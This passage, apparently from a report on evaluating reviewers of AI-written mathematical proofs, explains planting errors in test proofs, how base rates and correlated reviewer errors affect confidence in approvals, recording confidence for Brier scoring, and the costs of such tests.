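A tester can check whether reviewers find mistakes by inserting errors into some sound proofs and leaving others unaltered. Without the unaltered proofs, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Reviewers should also have to identify the error, since otherwise they could get credit for rejecting a flawed proof for a bad reason.

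Planted errors should resemble those that reviewers will meet. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, built a multiple-choice test for students new to proofs around common faults in proof writing. He checked his list of faults by surveying 228 mathematicians and holding two focus groups, then piloted the test with 187 students. A list of students' mistakes would be a poor guide to AI-written research proofs, in which referees have found invented citations and theorems quoted without their exceptions. A careless alteration can also introduce a change in notation or another clue that lets a reviewer spot the error without following the mathematics.

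Suppose a reviewer judges 20 proofs with planted errors and 20 sound ones, and rejects 14 of the first group and 4 of the second. The reviewer therefore approves 80% of sound proofs and 30% of flawed ones. If a share *b* of all submissions is correct, the chance that an approved proof is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b+0.3\,(1-b)}$$

| Share of submissions that are correct | Chance that an approved proof is correct | Chance that a rejected proof is correct |
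|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 7% |

A proof approved by the same reviewer is half as likely to be correct in the second case, because the reviewer sees many more flawed proofs and so approves more of them. A test with equal numbers of sound and flawed proofs can measure the reviewer's error rates. To work out how likely an approved proof is to be correct outside the test, someone must also estimate what share of real submissions are correct.

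A second approval helps. Suppose 20% of submissions are correct and the first reviewer has approved a proof, so that its chance of being correct is 40%. If an equally good reviewer makes mistakes independently and also approves it, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.3}=0.64$$

Shared blind spots reduce this gain. If the second reviewer approves 60% of the flawed proofs that the first one approved, instead of 30%, the chance that the proof is sound rises only to 47%. At 80%, the second approval adds no information, because the second reviewer is then as likely to approve those flawed proofs as sound ones.

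These figures are imprecise because they come from only 40 proofs. The reviewer approves 30% of flawed proofs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. When 20% of submissions are correct, an approved proof could have anywhere from a 28% to a 58% chance of being correct, even if the 80% approval rate for sound proofs is exact. Testing the reviewer on 100 flawed proofs instead of 20 would shrink the margin of error on the 30% from about 20 percentage points to 9.

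Reviewers who know that half the proofs contain errors may also search harder than they normally would. A tester can avoid this by mixing a few proofs already known to be correct or flawed into a reviewer's ordinary queue, with the reviewer's general consent but without saying which they are.

### Recording confidence before the answer

Reviewers should write down how sure they are before they learn the answer, because people who know the outcome tend to misremember what they expected. Lage and colleagues took this precaution by having people answer each question, then rate how easy it was before they saw whether they were right.

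A useful record includes the exact claim, the reviewer's probability that it is correct, the date and what the reviewer checked. "This looks good, 80%" is too vague to score because it could refer to the theorem, the written argument or the general approach. If the reviewer adds a second entry after a comprehension test or a new explanation, the tester can compare any change in confidence with any gain in accuracy, as Hong and Roth did.

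Once the answers are known, the tester can compute the reviewer's Brier score and compare it with the score for always stating the base rate. The reviewer in the example above would be well calibrated in giving each approved proof an 80% chance of being correct when 60% of submissions are correct. If the reviewer moved to a field where only 20% are correct and kept saying 80%, the average penalty on approved proofs would be 0.40. Saying 40% would reduce it to 0.24, though the reviewer would be no better at finding errors.

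It may take years to learn whether a real submission's proof is correct, and if the proof attracts little attention, no one may ever find out. Scoring reviewers only on settled cases can mislead, because a discovered error settles a case quickly, while a sound proof may remain officially unconfirmed. Including proofs whose correctness is already known in the queue gives reviewers some feedback in the meantime.

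### What the tests cost

| Test | Example of the cost |
|---|---|
| Predicting a model's output | 7 minutes and $2 per person for Buçinca and colleagues |
| Making real decisions with an AI | 10 minutes and $5 per person in the same study |
| Predicting changes inside a network with a planted mechanism | Training the networks, which took a single graphics card for *InterpBench* |
| Finding planted behaviours | 16 runs per model and tool configuration, or 11,648 runs for all 56 models and 13 configurations |
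| Answering questions about proofs and rebuilding them | An hour per student for Kambhamettu and colleagues, plus 80 comparisons by an instructor and further grading |
| Finding planted errors in research proofs | Roughly four to six weeks for one referee to read 40 proofs |

The last estimate assumes that a referee works at the pace of First Proof's second batch. It leaves out the time to plant the errors and to check that the other proofs are sound. In the search for planted behaviours, the investigator itself wrote about 290 million tokens, because each run continued until the agent had produced 25,000 tokens.

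Testing can cost more than the low pay per person suggests. Lage and colleagues discarded the data of more than half the people they recruited, mostly because those people had failed the practice questions. Testers can save some money by reusing ready-made tests, which the website *Proof Comprehension Tests* collects for this purpose.

Testing a reviewer on a new AI-written proof requires new questions, and whoever writes and grades them must first understand the proof. Nobody yet understands the 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis proof well enough to do this. For that proof, asking the reviewer to apply the method to a new case is more practical, because a proof assistant can check the result even if no examiner understands the original. The reviewer would still have to explain why the method works in the new case, and a person would have to judge that explanation.
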